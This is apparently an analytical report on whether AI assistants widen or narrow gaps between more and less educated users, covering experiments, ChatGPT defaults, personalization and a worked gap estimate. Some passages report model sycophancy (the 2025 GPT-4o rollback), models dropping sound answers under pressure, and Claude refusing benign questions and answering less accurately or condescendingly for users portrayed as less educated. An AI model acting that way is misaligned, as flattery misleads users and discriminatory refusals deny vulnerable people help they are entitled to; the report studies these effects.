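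After the task, everybody answered three more questions without AI, in which they explained the root cause to the boss, interpreted the report's figure and recalled a fact. Less educated people who had used the assistant did better than those who had not, so they had retained something from using it. The gap between more and less educated people appeared to narrow from 0.300 to 0.200, but this could easily be due to chance. All of the improvement came from the root cause question. On the other two, people who had used AI did slightly worse, though not significantly so. They had probably remembered the assistant's diagnosis without understanding the report any better.

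Among participants who asked the assistant for a lot of help, those who spent longer than average on the task scored 0.732 on later questions about what they remembered, while those who rushed scored 0.065, although both groups had submitted equally good replies. Conscientious people may simply take longer and remember more. Similar shares of less educated (27%) and more educated (28%) participants both asked for a lot of help and spent longer than average on the task.

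### How more educated people used the assistant

The chat logs show small differences between more and less educated users. Both groups sent about three messages and asked for help with about 61% of the task. But 22% of the more educated users deliberately spread their requests over several steps, compared with 14% of the less educated. The more educated users also scored 0.174 standard deviations higher on an index of asking for disciplined, evidence-based reasoning and supplying relevant background, though this difference was only weakly significant. Sixty percent of them pasted AI text as their entire answer, compared with 70% of the less educated users.

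Asking for evidence-based reasoning is a way of configuring an assistant, so this index is probably the closest existing measure of how configuration varies with education. The average more educated user scores higher than about 57% of less educated users, which suggests a modest difference. Even this may overstate the difference, because supplying background can raise a user's score without changing how the assistant behaves.

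In the study by Cruces and colleagues, people who pasted the AI's whole answer scored slightly higher than those who pasted part of it, and much higher than those who paraphrased it. This gives little support to their suggestion that more educated people kept a small lead partly because they combined AI text with their own. If more educated users did gain from how they worked with the AI, the gain more likely came from what they asked for.

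The experiment also gave both groups the same assistant, tutorial and reason to try. It required participants to have a personal computer and excluded people who had not finished secondary school, who might have struggled more or gained more.

### Better essays, but not necessarily better writers

Research on student writing also supports the view that AI narrows differences between users. In one experiment, students wrote one essay with AI and one without. Everyone's work scored higher with AI when rated by software that analyses writing quality, and weaker writers gained the most. Stronger writers did not seem to use AI in more sophisticated ways, which counts against the idea that more skilled people always find better uses for a new tool.

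Gaps between users also appear to have narrowed outside experiments. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in California, researchers found that after ChatGPT's release, writing improved most among students with weaker English. By late 2023, the gap between them and stronger English speakers had disappeared, and in some cases it had reversed. But the narrowing occurred mostly among students of higher socioeconomic status, so a tool can reduce one kind of inequality without reducing another.

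Neither result shows whether weaker writers learned from seeing their sentences improved or just let ChatGPT write them.

### Advice that the user has to choose from

AI had the opposite effect among 640 small business owners in Kenya. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave half of them a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp in 2023. Its system prompt instructed it to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other half received a standard business guide, which almost none of them mentioned when describing changes to their businesses.

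The researchers found no average effect on revenue and profits over the next two months. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the assistant lowered the performance of businesses that had been below the median by nearly 10%, and may have raised that of businesses above it by over 15%. The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain.

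Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, about two dozen suggestions each on average, but they followed different suggestions. Among weaker owners without the assistant, 39% mentioned discounts or advertising when asked what they had changed. With the assistant, the share was about 12 percentage points higher. Stronger owners described changes that suited their own business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or stocking a new car wash detergent.

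Cutting prices is standard advice, but it can easily do harm. If the café owner in the earlier example took 10% off her average sale of $9, she would keep $5.10 of each sale after ingredients instead of $6. She would then need about 131 customers a day to cover rent and wages, up from 111. An assistant that suggests a discount without asking about her margins may ruin her business with advice that is reasonable in general.

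The explanation that judgement produced the Kenyan results is less certain than the results themselves. The researchers looked for an explanation only after they had seen who gained and who lost. A February 2024 draft by Otis and colleagues attributed the difference to weaker owners asking about harder tasks, but their later analysis found no meaningful difference in what people asked. Stronger owners may also have had more money to act on good advice. Weaker business performance also does not imply little education, since the median owner in the study had a college degree.

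### Medical decisions with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI models did alone with how well people did when using them. From August to October 2024, 1,298 people in Britain read about everyday medical problems and imagined having them. They had to choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

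| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right action about as often as the control group did, but they were less likely to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

Users lost help from the models both when they described the problem and when they gave their answer. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they received the full description, but in only 66% to 73% of conversations when people described the problem themselves. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues examined closely, the user's first message left out necessary information, and in nine of those the user never added any. The loss was even larger at the answer stage, where many people left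 out a relevant condition that their chatbot had mentioned. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that people finally named, 39% were correct, so people were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

The participants earned £2.25 and had no real symptoms. Actual patients would know more about how they felt and have more reason to read carefully, though they might also be frightened. The main comparison shows that ordinary users can fail to benefit from a capable model. It does not separate people by education, so it cannot show whether less educated users fail more often.

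People with some medical knowledge seem to do much better. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students, in which those with AI gave the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% without it. The students with AI may have known which details to provide and which suggestions to dismiss. The two trials used different cases, so they can't be compared exactly, but together they suggest that AI could widen the gap in medical judgement between people with and without medical knowledge.

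### Skill with AI as a new dividing line

Anand and Idan (2026) argue in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* that skill with AI itself matters most. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning about large language models. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while others could use anything except a language model. On the final exam, the students with ChatGPT averaged 56% and the others 48%. But 20 students without ChatGPT dropped out, compared with nine who had it, so the remaining groups may not have been comparable.

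"AI interaction competence" predicted who gained more from ChatGPT, but grades and prior knowledge did not. Anand and Idan define this competence as the ability to write precise prompts, check the answers and keep refining them. Novices with this skill gained the most, much more than novices without it. This competence, like prompting skill in general, overlaps only partly with customization literacy.

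The result depends on how the researchers measured competence, and they contradict themselves on this. They first list it among the subjects on which students rated their own knowledge before the experiment. Later they write that the researchers inferred it from students' behaviour, not from self-ratings, but they describe no task or scoring method.

If students did rate themselves, the study found that those who considered themselves good with AI learned more from it. Random errors in these ratings would tend to make a real effect look smaller, so competence might matter even more than the study suggests. But ratings also reflect confidence and enthusiasm, which could produce the same result without any difference in skill. This is especially likely because the students were learning about language models. Someone who reads about AI for fun would probably rate their own skill highly, enjoy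 the assignment and study harder. Controlling for earlier exam scores, as Anand and Idan did, would not remove that advantage.

The lack of an effect from grades is also weak evidence that grades don't matter, because a study this small could easily miss a modest effect and its participants had all been admitted to the same university. The study can't show whether competence with AI varies with education or class, as the argument about configuration requires.

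Some novices with ChatGPT also received a conceptual roadmap, which listed the essential topics in a recommended order. They averaged 45% on the exam, compared with 38% for novices who had ChatGPT alone. Their scores also varied less, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points instead of 22. Less competent students seemed to benefit more. Requiring another group to study for an extra hour each day made no difference.

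The roadmap results are promising but weak. Neither the difference in averages nor the larger benefit for less competent students was statistically significant by the usual standard. Anand and Idan divided the novices who had ChatGPT into four groups. Even if all the students with ChatGPT had been novices, an even split would have put only about 22 in each group, and in groups that small, chance could almost account for the difference in spread.

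*AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a similar benefit from structure among people studying for a bar exam. Their scores rose by 15.7 percentage points with an ordinary assistant, 18.5 with one set up as a teacher, and 22.8 with an interface that organised the interaction as a structured scene. The structured version seemed to help people with more and less AI literacy alike, though each subgroup had only 15 to 22 people. If structure helps everyone, it raises the average but doesn't necessarily close the gap, whereas the roadmap appeared to close it.

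### Why the results differ

Whether AI narrows the gap between users depends largely on whether it can produce the finished answer. Suppose a person working alone would score p, the AI would score a, and the AI contributes a share r of the submitted answer. The person then scores (1 − r)p + ra. If two people use the same AI to the same extent, its contribution is the same for both, and the gap between them shrinks to (1 − r) times its original size. When r is 0.75, three quarters of the gap disappears, as in the Argentine experiment, even if neither person has learned anything.

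To profit from an AI's suggestion, a business owner has to decide whether it suits her business and then carry it out. Otis and colleagues point out that in earlier experiments the AI's suggestions were nearly all good or nearly all bad, while the Kenyan business owners they studied received a mixture of good and bad ones. Suppose that half of an assistant's suggestions would raise profits by 10% and half would lower them by 10%. An owner who picks a good one 80% of the time gains 6% on average, while one who picks a good one 40% of the time loses 2%.

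The Argentine participants also had an easier start than the British ones because their assistant already had the report, so they could type "answer my boss's questions" and get something useful. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a person's own problem and a ready-made case the preformulation gap. Someone who does not know that a stiff neck matters may not mention it, and a chatbot told only about a headache may recommend rest.

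AI can help less educated users more and still increase inequality between less and more educated people if access is unequal. In Argentina, the assistant raised scores by 1.242 standard deviations for less educated people and 0.834 for more educated people. The gap between the two groups as a whole would grow if the more educated were over 1.5 times as likely to have the assistant. If 49.0% of the more educated group and 22.3% of the less educated group had had it, the rates at which the most and least educated Europeans use AI, the gap would have risen from 0.548 to about 0.68 standard deviations.

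A tool can narrow the gap in what people produce without narrowing the gap in what they understand, as with the Turkish students whose practice scores rose with a chatbot while their exam scores fell. Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) found in *AI Meets the Classroom* that students who already knew more gained more understanding from access to AI than students who knew less. AI's effect on the number of topics students covered did not differ between the two groups. Weaker students could therefore keep up in how much they cover while falling behind in how well they understand it.

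How students use the assistant may partly explain who benefits. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), a randomized experiment with 318 university students, differences in benefit were associated with how students interacted with the assistant. This is consistent with the Argentine results on time spent, but the students and workers chose their own behaviour, so differences in learning ability may have caused the differences in behaviour.

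### Which results apply to beliefs

People form some beliefs by asking questions that an AI system can answer completely. Someone who asks which bin takes batteries, or what a word in a tenancy agreement means, only has to read and accept the answer. In such cases the levelling found in Argentina should carry over well, and people who start out knowing less have more to gain.

People form other beliefs in a way that is more like the medical decisions in Britain. They start with a vague worry, leave out things they do not know are relevant, hear several possibilities and settle on one. Asking whether to change jobs, or whether a politician's plan would work, also resembles the Kenyan experiment, because the user has to weigh the good and bad points in the answer. Cruces and colleagues also mention a university debating competition in which stronger debaters gained more from AI. Debating is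 closer to political reasoning than office correspondence is, although debaters want to win more than to be right.

People also keep their beliefs after they close the chatbot, so the later questions in the Argentine experiment are a better guide than the main task. The evidence of levelling was much weaker on those questions. People can reopen the chatbot for help with a tax form, but this doesn't help them notice that a confident colleague is wrong, because they must already suspect an error before they think of checking.

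The third premise is therefore false for many written tasks when everyone has the same AI, but it may be true for beliefs that require judgement. Nobody has shown that AI widens the knowledge gap between education groups. Of the experiments here, only the Argentine one compared these groups directly, and the gap in their performance without AI either shrank or did not change. The studies that found greater benefits for stronger users grouped people by profits, test scores or skill with AI, which overlap only partly with education. None of these experiments set out to compare age groups, so it is still unknown whether AI helps older people catch up.

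### What newer models may change

The Kenyan owners used GPT-4 in 2023, and the most capable models in the British trial date from 2024. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which should reduce the harm from choosing badly. In the earlier example, where each suggestion raises or lowers profits by 10%, someone who picks at random would gain 8% on average if nine in ten suggestions were good, up from nothing.

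Models could also close the preformulation gap by asking questions, as doctors do. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study in which doctors used only the referral letter and the patient's history to reach the diagnosis that was later accepted for 66 of 80 new patients. The paper proposes testing whether models ask key questions first and correct unsafe plans, instead of giving them complete cases. A model that did both reliably would most help people who do not know what to mention. A higher score on complete cases would not show that a model could do this. Bean and colleagues found that neither exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted well how real people would do with a model.

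Better models will not necessarily keep narrowing the gap. Cruces and colleagues note that the assistant in their experiment was good at what less educated people found hardest, such as organising information and writing fluently, and that the narrowing could weaken or reverse as AI becomes able to do more. They cite a theoretical model by Benzell and Myers in which inequality can change direction as AI improves. For example, AI might first help weak writers catch up, then take over so much routine work that success depends mainly on choosing which problem to work on, which more experienced people might do better.

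Stronger models also increase the disadvantage of having a weaker one. In the formula above, suppose two people each let AI contribute three quarters of an answer, but one pays for a model that would score half a standard deviation higher. That alone adds 0.375 standard deviations to the gap between them. This is almost as much as the 0.41 by which AI narrowed the gap in Argentina, where everyone who had an assistant had the same one.

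## What people who configure nothing receive

The argument's fourth premise is that people still need customization literacy even with defaults and automatic personalization. This is true of ChatGPT in late 2026, but mainly because of product decisions that OpenAI could reverse. In 2025, the company introduced a default that switched to a stronger model when a question seemed to need one, and use of stronger models rose sharply. It has since withdrawn that default, starting with people on its cheapest plans.

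Even people who change no settings can get different answers, depending on how they write, what the system has stored about them and which plan they are on.

### Answers that depend on who seems to be asking

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara tested whether models give worse answers to people who seem less educated or less fluent in English. They gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B 1,000 multiple-choice questions from science exams and 817 that invite popular misconceptions. They placed a short self-introduction by an invented user before each question. One user was a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate, and another, Alexei, wrote in simple English that he came from a small Russian village and had little schooling.

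On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when they received no introduction. Claude also refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions without an introduction and 3.0% of those from less educated Americans. Asked which bombs release an unusually large share of their energy as heat, Claude answered "nuclear" when there was no introduction. It told the less educated Russian user that it wasn't comfortable discussing explosives and suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users.

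These introductions differed in many ways at once, so the researchers also wrote a set in which only education and country changed. The table shows the share of science questions that each model answered correctly.

| Introduction | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
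| Iranian, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Only Claude clearly scored lower for less educated users, by 2.4 percentage points for the American and 25.5 for the Iranian. Refusals counted as failures, so this drop includes questions that Claude could have answered. Llama scored lower with any introduction than with none, and lower for the more educated American than for the less educated one. GPT-4 scored about the same for everyone here, but two to three points lower for less educated users with another set of introductions.

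Companies have since replaced these models several times, so the percentages don't describe any current product. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found, in later tests with user profiles, that how strongly a model reacts to a description of the user varies greatly. Those tests measured flattery, so they cannot show whether newer models still answer less educated people less accurately.

Hardly anyone opens a conversation with a paragraph about their schooling, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues admit that the introductions in their study were caricatures. The study matters today mostly because an assistant with memory may gather similar information from past chats, without the user deciding to provide it. The way people write could also reveal their education, but the experiment can't show how much that matters, because the introductions combined simple or non-standard English with facts about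 the user's life.

### Plain questions get plain answers

Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, examined about a million Claude conversations from one week in November 2025. They had Claude estimate how many years of schooling a person would need to understand each user's prompts and Claude's replies. The average for prompts and the average for replies had a correlation of 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 50 American states (counting Washington, D.C.). Appel and colleagues conclude that Claude can give highly sophisticated replies but tends to do so only for sophisticated prompts.

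Sophistication measures how hard a text is to read, not how good it is, so this is not strong evidence that the default gives more to people who already have more. "With 80 customers a day you would lose $67,200" takes little schooling to understand, and it is the most useful sentence the café owner could receive. A long reply that accepted her figure of 200 customers and was full of accounting terms would score higher. Good teachers also match their vocabulary to the person they are teaching.

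The subject of a conversation probably explains much of the match between prompts and replies. Prompts and replies about software both required 13.8 years of schooling on average, while prompts about managing everyday life required 9.1 and the replies 9.4. Someone who asks about database errors will get a technical answer however they word the question.

Averages can also match closely when individual conversations don't. Suppose countries typically differ by half a year of schooling, while conversations within a country differ by three years. If prompts and replies were unrelated within every country, the country averages could still have a correlation of 0.925, while the correlation across individual conversations would be below 0.03. The true correlation across conversations is surely much higher, since hard subjects need hard words in both prompt and reply, but readers cannot calculate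 it from the published correlations.

The same data give some reason to doubt that plain prompts fail. Claude rated itself successful in about 70% of tasks that required less than a high school education and 66% of college-level ones, so by its own assessment, people with simpler requests got what they asked for slightly more often. These ratings would not show whether people asked for the right thing.

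Experience may still help. In a later edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) reported that people who had used Claude for six months or more had a 10% higher success rate. Their choice of tasks and their country did not explain the difference. They may have learned to use Claude better, or people who were already good with AI may have signed up earlier. If learning is the explanation, skilled users can still get better results than the default gives on its own.

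### A flattering default for everyone

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described the update as improving how the model saved memories and solved science and mathematics problems. Four days later, the company reversed the update because the model had become too agreeable.

OpenAI uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in training. According to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. The resulting model gave replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The experiments on sycophancy found that people tend to rate flattering answers more highly, so a company that trains on ratings can unintentionally train a model to flatter.

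OpenAI pointed out that users could shape the model's behaviour with custom instructions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. In the survey by Skjuve and colleagues, about 20% of users said they had personalized an AI companion in a lasting way. Even if the same share of ChatGPT's users had written custom instructions and all of them had asked for honest criticism, 400 million people would have had no such protection. The real number was probably higher, because many people use the field for their job title or preferred tone. An instruction also may not have worked well on that version, since older models often ignored such requests or overreacted to them.

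The correction reached people who configure nothing as widely as the mistake had. OpenAI took four days to restore a less flattering model for everyone, including users who had never noticed a change. Teaching people to write instructions could not have done as much as quickly. A good default matters far more than good controls to people who leave the settings alone.

These people also benefited from users who noticed the problem and spoke up, whom OpenAI thanked. When everyone shares one default, a few demanding users can get it fixed for everyone, much as a few careful shoppers can keep a store from overcharging the rest.

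OpenAI promised to train models away from sycophancy and to test them more before release, which helps everybody. It also promised more personalization and a choice of several default personalities, arguing that a single default can't suit 500 million people. Those controls help only the people who use them, and they don't replace an honest default.

### Automatic reasoning, introduced and withdrawn

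Before August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, had to select it themselves. GPT-5 replaced most of the old menu with what OpenAI called "a single auto-switching system". This system sent some questions to a slower reasoning model when it predicted that doing so might help.

A few days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave figures for the share of users using a reasoning model each day. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quoted them and remarked on how few people had used the old menu to upgrade from GPT-4o.

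| | Before GPT-5 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Free users | under 1% | 7% |
| Plus subscribers | 7% | 24% |
| Ratio | over 7 | 3.4 |
| Gap in percentage points | over 6 | 17 |

Free users gained proportionally more than subscribers, so the ratio between the two groups fell by at least half, even though the gap in percentage points nearly tripled. This pattern is usual when something rare starts to spread, so the wider gap does not show that automatic switching favoured subscribers in the long run.

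Before the change, only 7% of Plus subscribers used a reasoning model on a given day, even though they were paying for better models. Many had no need for one, because a request for a recipe does not call for lengthy reasoning. But the share more than tripled within days, too fast for people to have learned a new skill. Altman's figures do not separate automatic switching from deliberate choice, so some of the rise may have come from curiosity about a new product. They also do not show whether the answers improved.

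Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that some users disliked the new system. OpenAI had removed the older models from ordinary accounts without notice. In another post, Willison (2025) described how Altman first promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and then, by 12 August, restored it for all paying users. People who disliked the new default could therefore avoid it by subscribing, but avoiding a default is not always an improvement. GPT-4o was an older model, and OpenAI had needed to correct it for flattery a few months earlier.

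Automatic switching lasted four months for Free and Go users. On 11 December 2025, OpenAI announced that they would get the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected "Thinking" from a menu. OpenAI said the change was "to maximize choice". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes it to cost-cutting in the headline and says in the article that the company was betting that people would not notice.

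Cost is the more convincing explanation. Free users could already request reasoning manually, so the change only assured them that the system would not switch without being told to. OpenAI also kept automatic switching for Plus and Pro subscribers for another nine months, which would be odd if it had wanted to give people more choice. But it retired the feature for subscribers too in September 2026, except for switches made for safety reasons, which suggests that saving money on free users was not its only motive. OpenAI may also have found that people disliked waiting for reasoning they had not requested.

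In January 2026, OpenAI shortened Standard, the default thinking time for ChatGPT's reasoning model, because it had seen that users preferred faster responses. It made a further small cut in February. It had also lowered the Extended setting by mistake and later restored it, so people who had chosen Extended got their longer thinking time back, while people who had left the setting alone kept the shorter one. Preferring speed is reasonable when someone wants a film recommendation, but users notice a delay more easily than an error that more thinking would have prevented.

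If free users went back to their old habits in December 2025, fewer than one in a hundred would use reasoning on a given day. That share is probably too low. In August 2026, OpenAI gave Free and Go users a separate Think button, which is easier to find than a menu item, and removed the limit on their text chats, subject to safeguards against abuse. GPT-6, which began reaching them in October, can start to answer while still thinking and add findings without another prompt. Improvements like these could make the choice between fast and slow models matter less.

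Automatic switching spared people from choosing a model, so it could replace only part of customization literacy. A reasoning model might be more likely to flag 200 customers a day as a doubtful figure, but a user who wanted it to check for doubtful figures still had to say so.

### Personalization that nobody asked for

In May 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default for every ChatGPT user. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* reports that, in OpenAI's tests, the model made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor on high-stakes questions in fields such as medicine, law and finance. Everyone received this improvement without doing anything. The model could also draw more on a user's past chats, uploaded files and connected Gmail account, but at first only for Plus and Pro subscribers on the web.

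A month later, OpenAI upgraded memory so that ChatGPT automatically selects the most important details about a user and keeps them up to date. The upgrade again went first to Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States, and it doubled the amount ChatGPT could remember about them. Free and Go users were to follow within weeks.

Personalization of this kind can partly replace configuration. Suppose the café owner had mentioned months earlier that her market stall drew 80 customers on a good day. An assistant that remembered this could question the figure of 200 without being told to push back. Such an assistant could also help people who leave out important facts, as many participants in the British medical experiment did. Since July 2026, American adults on free and paid plans have been able to connect their medical records to ChatGPT, so a person who does not think to mention a medicine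 may still get advice that takes it into account. But people have to know about this option and choose to use it.

A record of someone's chats, however, contains what they liked as well as what is true of them. If the café owner had responded warmly to encouragement and ended conversations that turned critical, a system that learned from this would give her the supportive version of the business plan without her asking, and she might take it for a neutral assessment. Jain and colleagues found that summaries of past chats made only some of the models they tested more agreeable, so the outcome depends on how companies train their models to use such information.

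An OpenAI update in June 2026 was meant to make the model change course more readily when a user objects to its answer, rather than give much the same answer again. The same behavior is an improvement if the user has spotted a mistake, but if the user is merely insisting, it means abandoning a sound position, as models did in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues.

Personalization could also enlarge a small difference in skill. If a person once tells an assistant to be critical, it may remember and stay critical in every later chat. If someone never asks, the assistant can adapt only to their reactions, so a single request could make the two users' experiences differ for months. But memory also makes that request more useful to anyone who makes it, including people who would never find the custom instructions field. Whether the gap grows depends on whether assistants prompt people to state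 a preference or wait for them to do so.

Personalization also weakens the protection that people get from sharing a default with more demanding users. In April 2025, everyone who complained about GPT-4o had noticed much the same behaviour, and OpenAI could fix it by reversing one update. If an assistant is frank with people who appreciate frankness and flatters those who prefer flattery, neither group will complain. Companies would have to look for the problem themselves, for example by comparing the answers different users get to the same factual question.

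Some answers can stay the same for everyone. Since April 2026, ChatGPT has had a feature called Fast answers, which responds to common requests for information, such as a list of the Seven Wonders of the World, without using memory or past chats. OpenAI uses the feature for speed, but it also shows that a company can personalize some replies and not others. Deciding what to personalize is harder for questions such as whether to open a café, because personal facts improve the answer but personal preferences can make it worse.

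### What a subscription adds

Most people use ChatGPT without paying. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reports more than 50 million subscribers among over 900 million weekly users, or about one in 18. The default service for nonsubscribers is therefore the main test of how well ChatGPT serves people who configure nothing.

In May 2026, free users and subscribers shared the same default model. By October, Plus and Pro subscribers had GPT-6 Sol in ordinary chats, while Free and Go users had GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI states which plan gets which model, but not how much more accurate Sol's answers are. The difference could be slight for everyday questions and larger for hard ones.

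Many of the other advantages of paying are temporary. OpenAI's tool that lets users connect bank accounts and ask about their finances reached American Pro subscribers on 15 May 2026, Plus subscribers on 26 June, and Free and Go users on 2 October. A library for reusing files reached free plans less than two months after paid ones. But new features keep arriving, so subscribers are always some months ahead. This fits Norris's stratification forecast for the internet, although any single feature looks like normalization with a short delay.

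The Plus plan cost $20 a month in April 2026, or $240 a year. That is 0.8% of a $30,000 income and 0.16% of a $150,000 income, so the poorer person spends five times as large a share of their income on the same subscription. To subscribe, a person also has to believe that a better model would be worth paying for, and people who use AI mainly for quick searches have little reason to think so.

OpenAI also gives away better access, often to highly educated people, so access to better AI can depend on education even when nobody pays. In 2026 it offered verified American clinicians a free version of ChatGPT with medical search and citations. Faculty and postdoctoral researchers could apply for a free year with usage limits like those of the Pro plan, and university students in the United States and Canada could claim $100 of credit for OpenAI's coding tool. There are good reasons for such offers,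 and a doctor's patients may benefit more than the doctor does.

A subscription can therefore make up for some lack of skill in configuring AI. Plus subscribers get GPT-6 Sol even if they have never opened a settings menu, while free users get GPT-6 Luna however well they know the settings.

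## A worked estimate of the gap

A short formula shows how the four premises combine. The average benefit B that a group of people gets from AI is

B = u × (d + c × e)

Here u is the share of the group that uses AI, d is the benefit an average user gets from the default, c is the share of users who configure their assistants, and e is the extra benefit they get from doing so. Benefit means an improvement in knowledge or judgement, and people who do not use AI count as getting none.

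Under the first premise, c is higher among more educated people, and under the second, e is positive. Under the third, d is not so much higher for less educated people that it cancels their disadvantage. Under the fourth, e stays well above zero as defaults improve.

### The starting case

| Input | More educated | Less educated | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| u, share using AI | 0.49 | 0.223 | Eurostat survey, 2025 |
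| d, benefit from the default | 1 | 1 | Invented |
| c, share of users who configure | 0.40 | 0.20 | Invented |
| e, extra benefit from configuring | 0.5 | 0.5 | Invented |

Only u comes from measurement. Setting d to 1 fixes the unit, so every result is a multiple of the benefit one user gets from an unconfigured assistant. But giving both groups the same d is an assumption, and so is the 50% gain from configuring.

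The more educated group gets 0.49 × (1 + 0.40 × 0.5), or 0.588, and the less educated group gets 0.223 × (1 + 0.20 × 0.5), or 0.245. The gap is 0.343. If 30% of users in each group configured their assistants, the gap would be 0.307. Unequal configuration therefore accounts for about a tenth of the gap, and unequal use for the rest.

Now suppose 95% of each group uses AI. The benefits become 1.14 and 1.045, and the gap shrinks to 0.095. The whole gap now comes from configuration, whose contribution has grown from 0.036 to 0.095 because more people use AI and can gain from configuring it.

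This calculation assumes that latecomers configure as often as earlier users. If none of the latecomers did, the gap at 95% use would be about 0.076. Use that high is also a long way off, since 64% of Europeans who had not used generative AI said this was mainly because they did not need it, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026).

Errors in the published rates have little effect on the gap. Watanabe notes that Eurostat first reported 48.7% and 22.4%, which would give a gap of 0.338 instead of 0.343. A more serious problem is that the survey records only whether people used AI at all in the past three months, so someone who tried it once counts as much as someone who uses it every day.

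### How plausible the invented values are

A survey of 2,002 British adults in December 2025, reported in *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), provides a partial check on c. Of those who used chatbots at least weekly, 74.8% said they did not change the tone settings, so at most about a quarter did. About 59% of the sample had a degree. If the same was true of the weekly users, values of 0.40 for people with degrees and 0.20 for those without would imply that 32% of weekly users configure. Lowering the values to 0.32 and 0.16 would match the survey and reduce configuration's share of the gap from 10% to 9%.

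Tone is a poor proxy for a request for criticism, however, and the estimate depends heavily on what counts as configuring. *Configurable AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports a survey of software developers in which 67.9% customized their AI tools at least occasionally, but only 17.9% did so actively, while the other 50% adjusted a few options. Even among these developers, 8.9% did not know they could configure an AI assistant.

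The difference between the groups' values of c matters more than the average, and research on earlier technologies suggests that a difference of 20 percentage points may be too large. *Digital Divide: Evidence from the 2020 Canadian Internet Use Survey* (Jasiak, MacKenzie and Tuvaandorj, 2026) used answers from 17,409 people to study four steps: using the internet, using email, banking online and paying digitally. The analysis of each step included only people who had taken the one before, much as c covers only people who already use AI. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, university graduates were roughly 9 to 12 percentage points more likely to take each step than people with a high school education or less.

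If education makes a similar difference to configuring AI, c might be 0.35 for one group and 0.25 for the other. Configuration would then account for about 5% of the current gap, and the gap at 95% use would be 0.048. This is probably a better guess than the starting case, but it is based on banking and payments, which people have practical reasons to take up, and few people have a comparable reason to open a settings menu.

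The value of e is harder to check. Raising it increases configuration's share of the gap. If configuring tripled the benefit of the default (e = 2), with c at its original values, configuration would account for a quarter of the current gap. Even if all the benefit came from configuring, its share would be only just under half, because use would still be unequal.

### Why the split depends on the method

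The estimate of a tenth depends on how the gap is divided between use and configuration. If the less educated group catches up in configuration first, while only 22.3% of it uses AI, the gap falls by 0.022, or 6.5%. If it catches up in use first, closing the configuration gap afterwards removes 0.049, or 14%. Neither order is more correct. Averaging the two gives 0.036, the same result as setting c to 0.30 for both groups.

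Jasiak and colleagues faced the same problem when they asked why older and less educated Canadians banked online less. They averaged over every possible order of the causes, a method called a Shapley decomposition. But they used a fixed order for their four steps, in which a difference at a late step counts only for people who reached that step.

They also tested whether digital skill explained the education gap. Among internet users, people with little schooling were 5.5 percentage points less likely to bank online, but the gap fell to 2.1 points when comparing people with similar digital literacy scores. If configuring AI resembles online banking, skill may explain more than half of the difference in c, and trust, habit or interest the rest. But the scores were based on which digital tasks people said they performed, so they partly measure willingness to do those tasks.

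Other studies show how easily a decomposition can be overinterpreted. In *The gen AI gender gap*, 50% of men and 37% of women used generative AI, and self-assessed knowledge of AI accounted for three quarters of the difference. Lessons would not necessarily close three quarters of the gap, since people may feel knowledgeable because they use AI. *The Gender Gap in Digital Skills at Work* (Whelan, Brosnan and McGuinness, 2026) found a gap of about 16 percentage points between men and women in Europe in performing advanced digital tasks, and observed factors accounted for only 30% of it.

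### Changing the inputs

In the table below, a positive gap favours the more educated group. Each case changes only the inputs named in the first column.

| Case | Gap at current use | Gap at 95% use in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.343 | 0.095 |
| Default helps less educated users more (d = 1.5 for them) | 0.231 | −0.380 |
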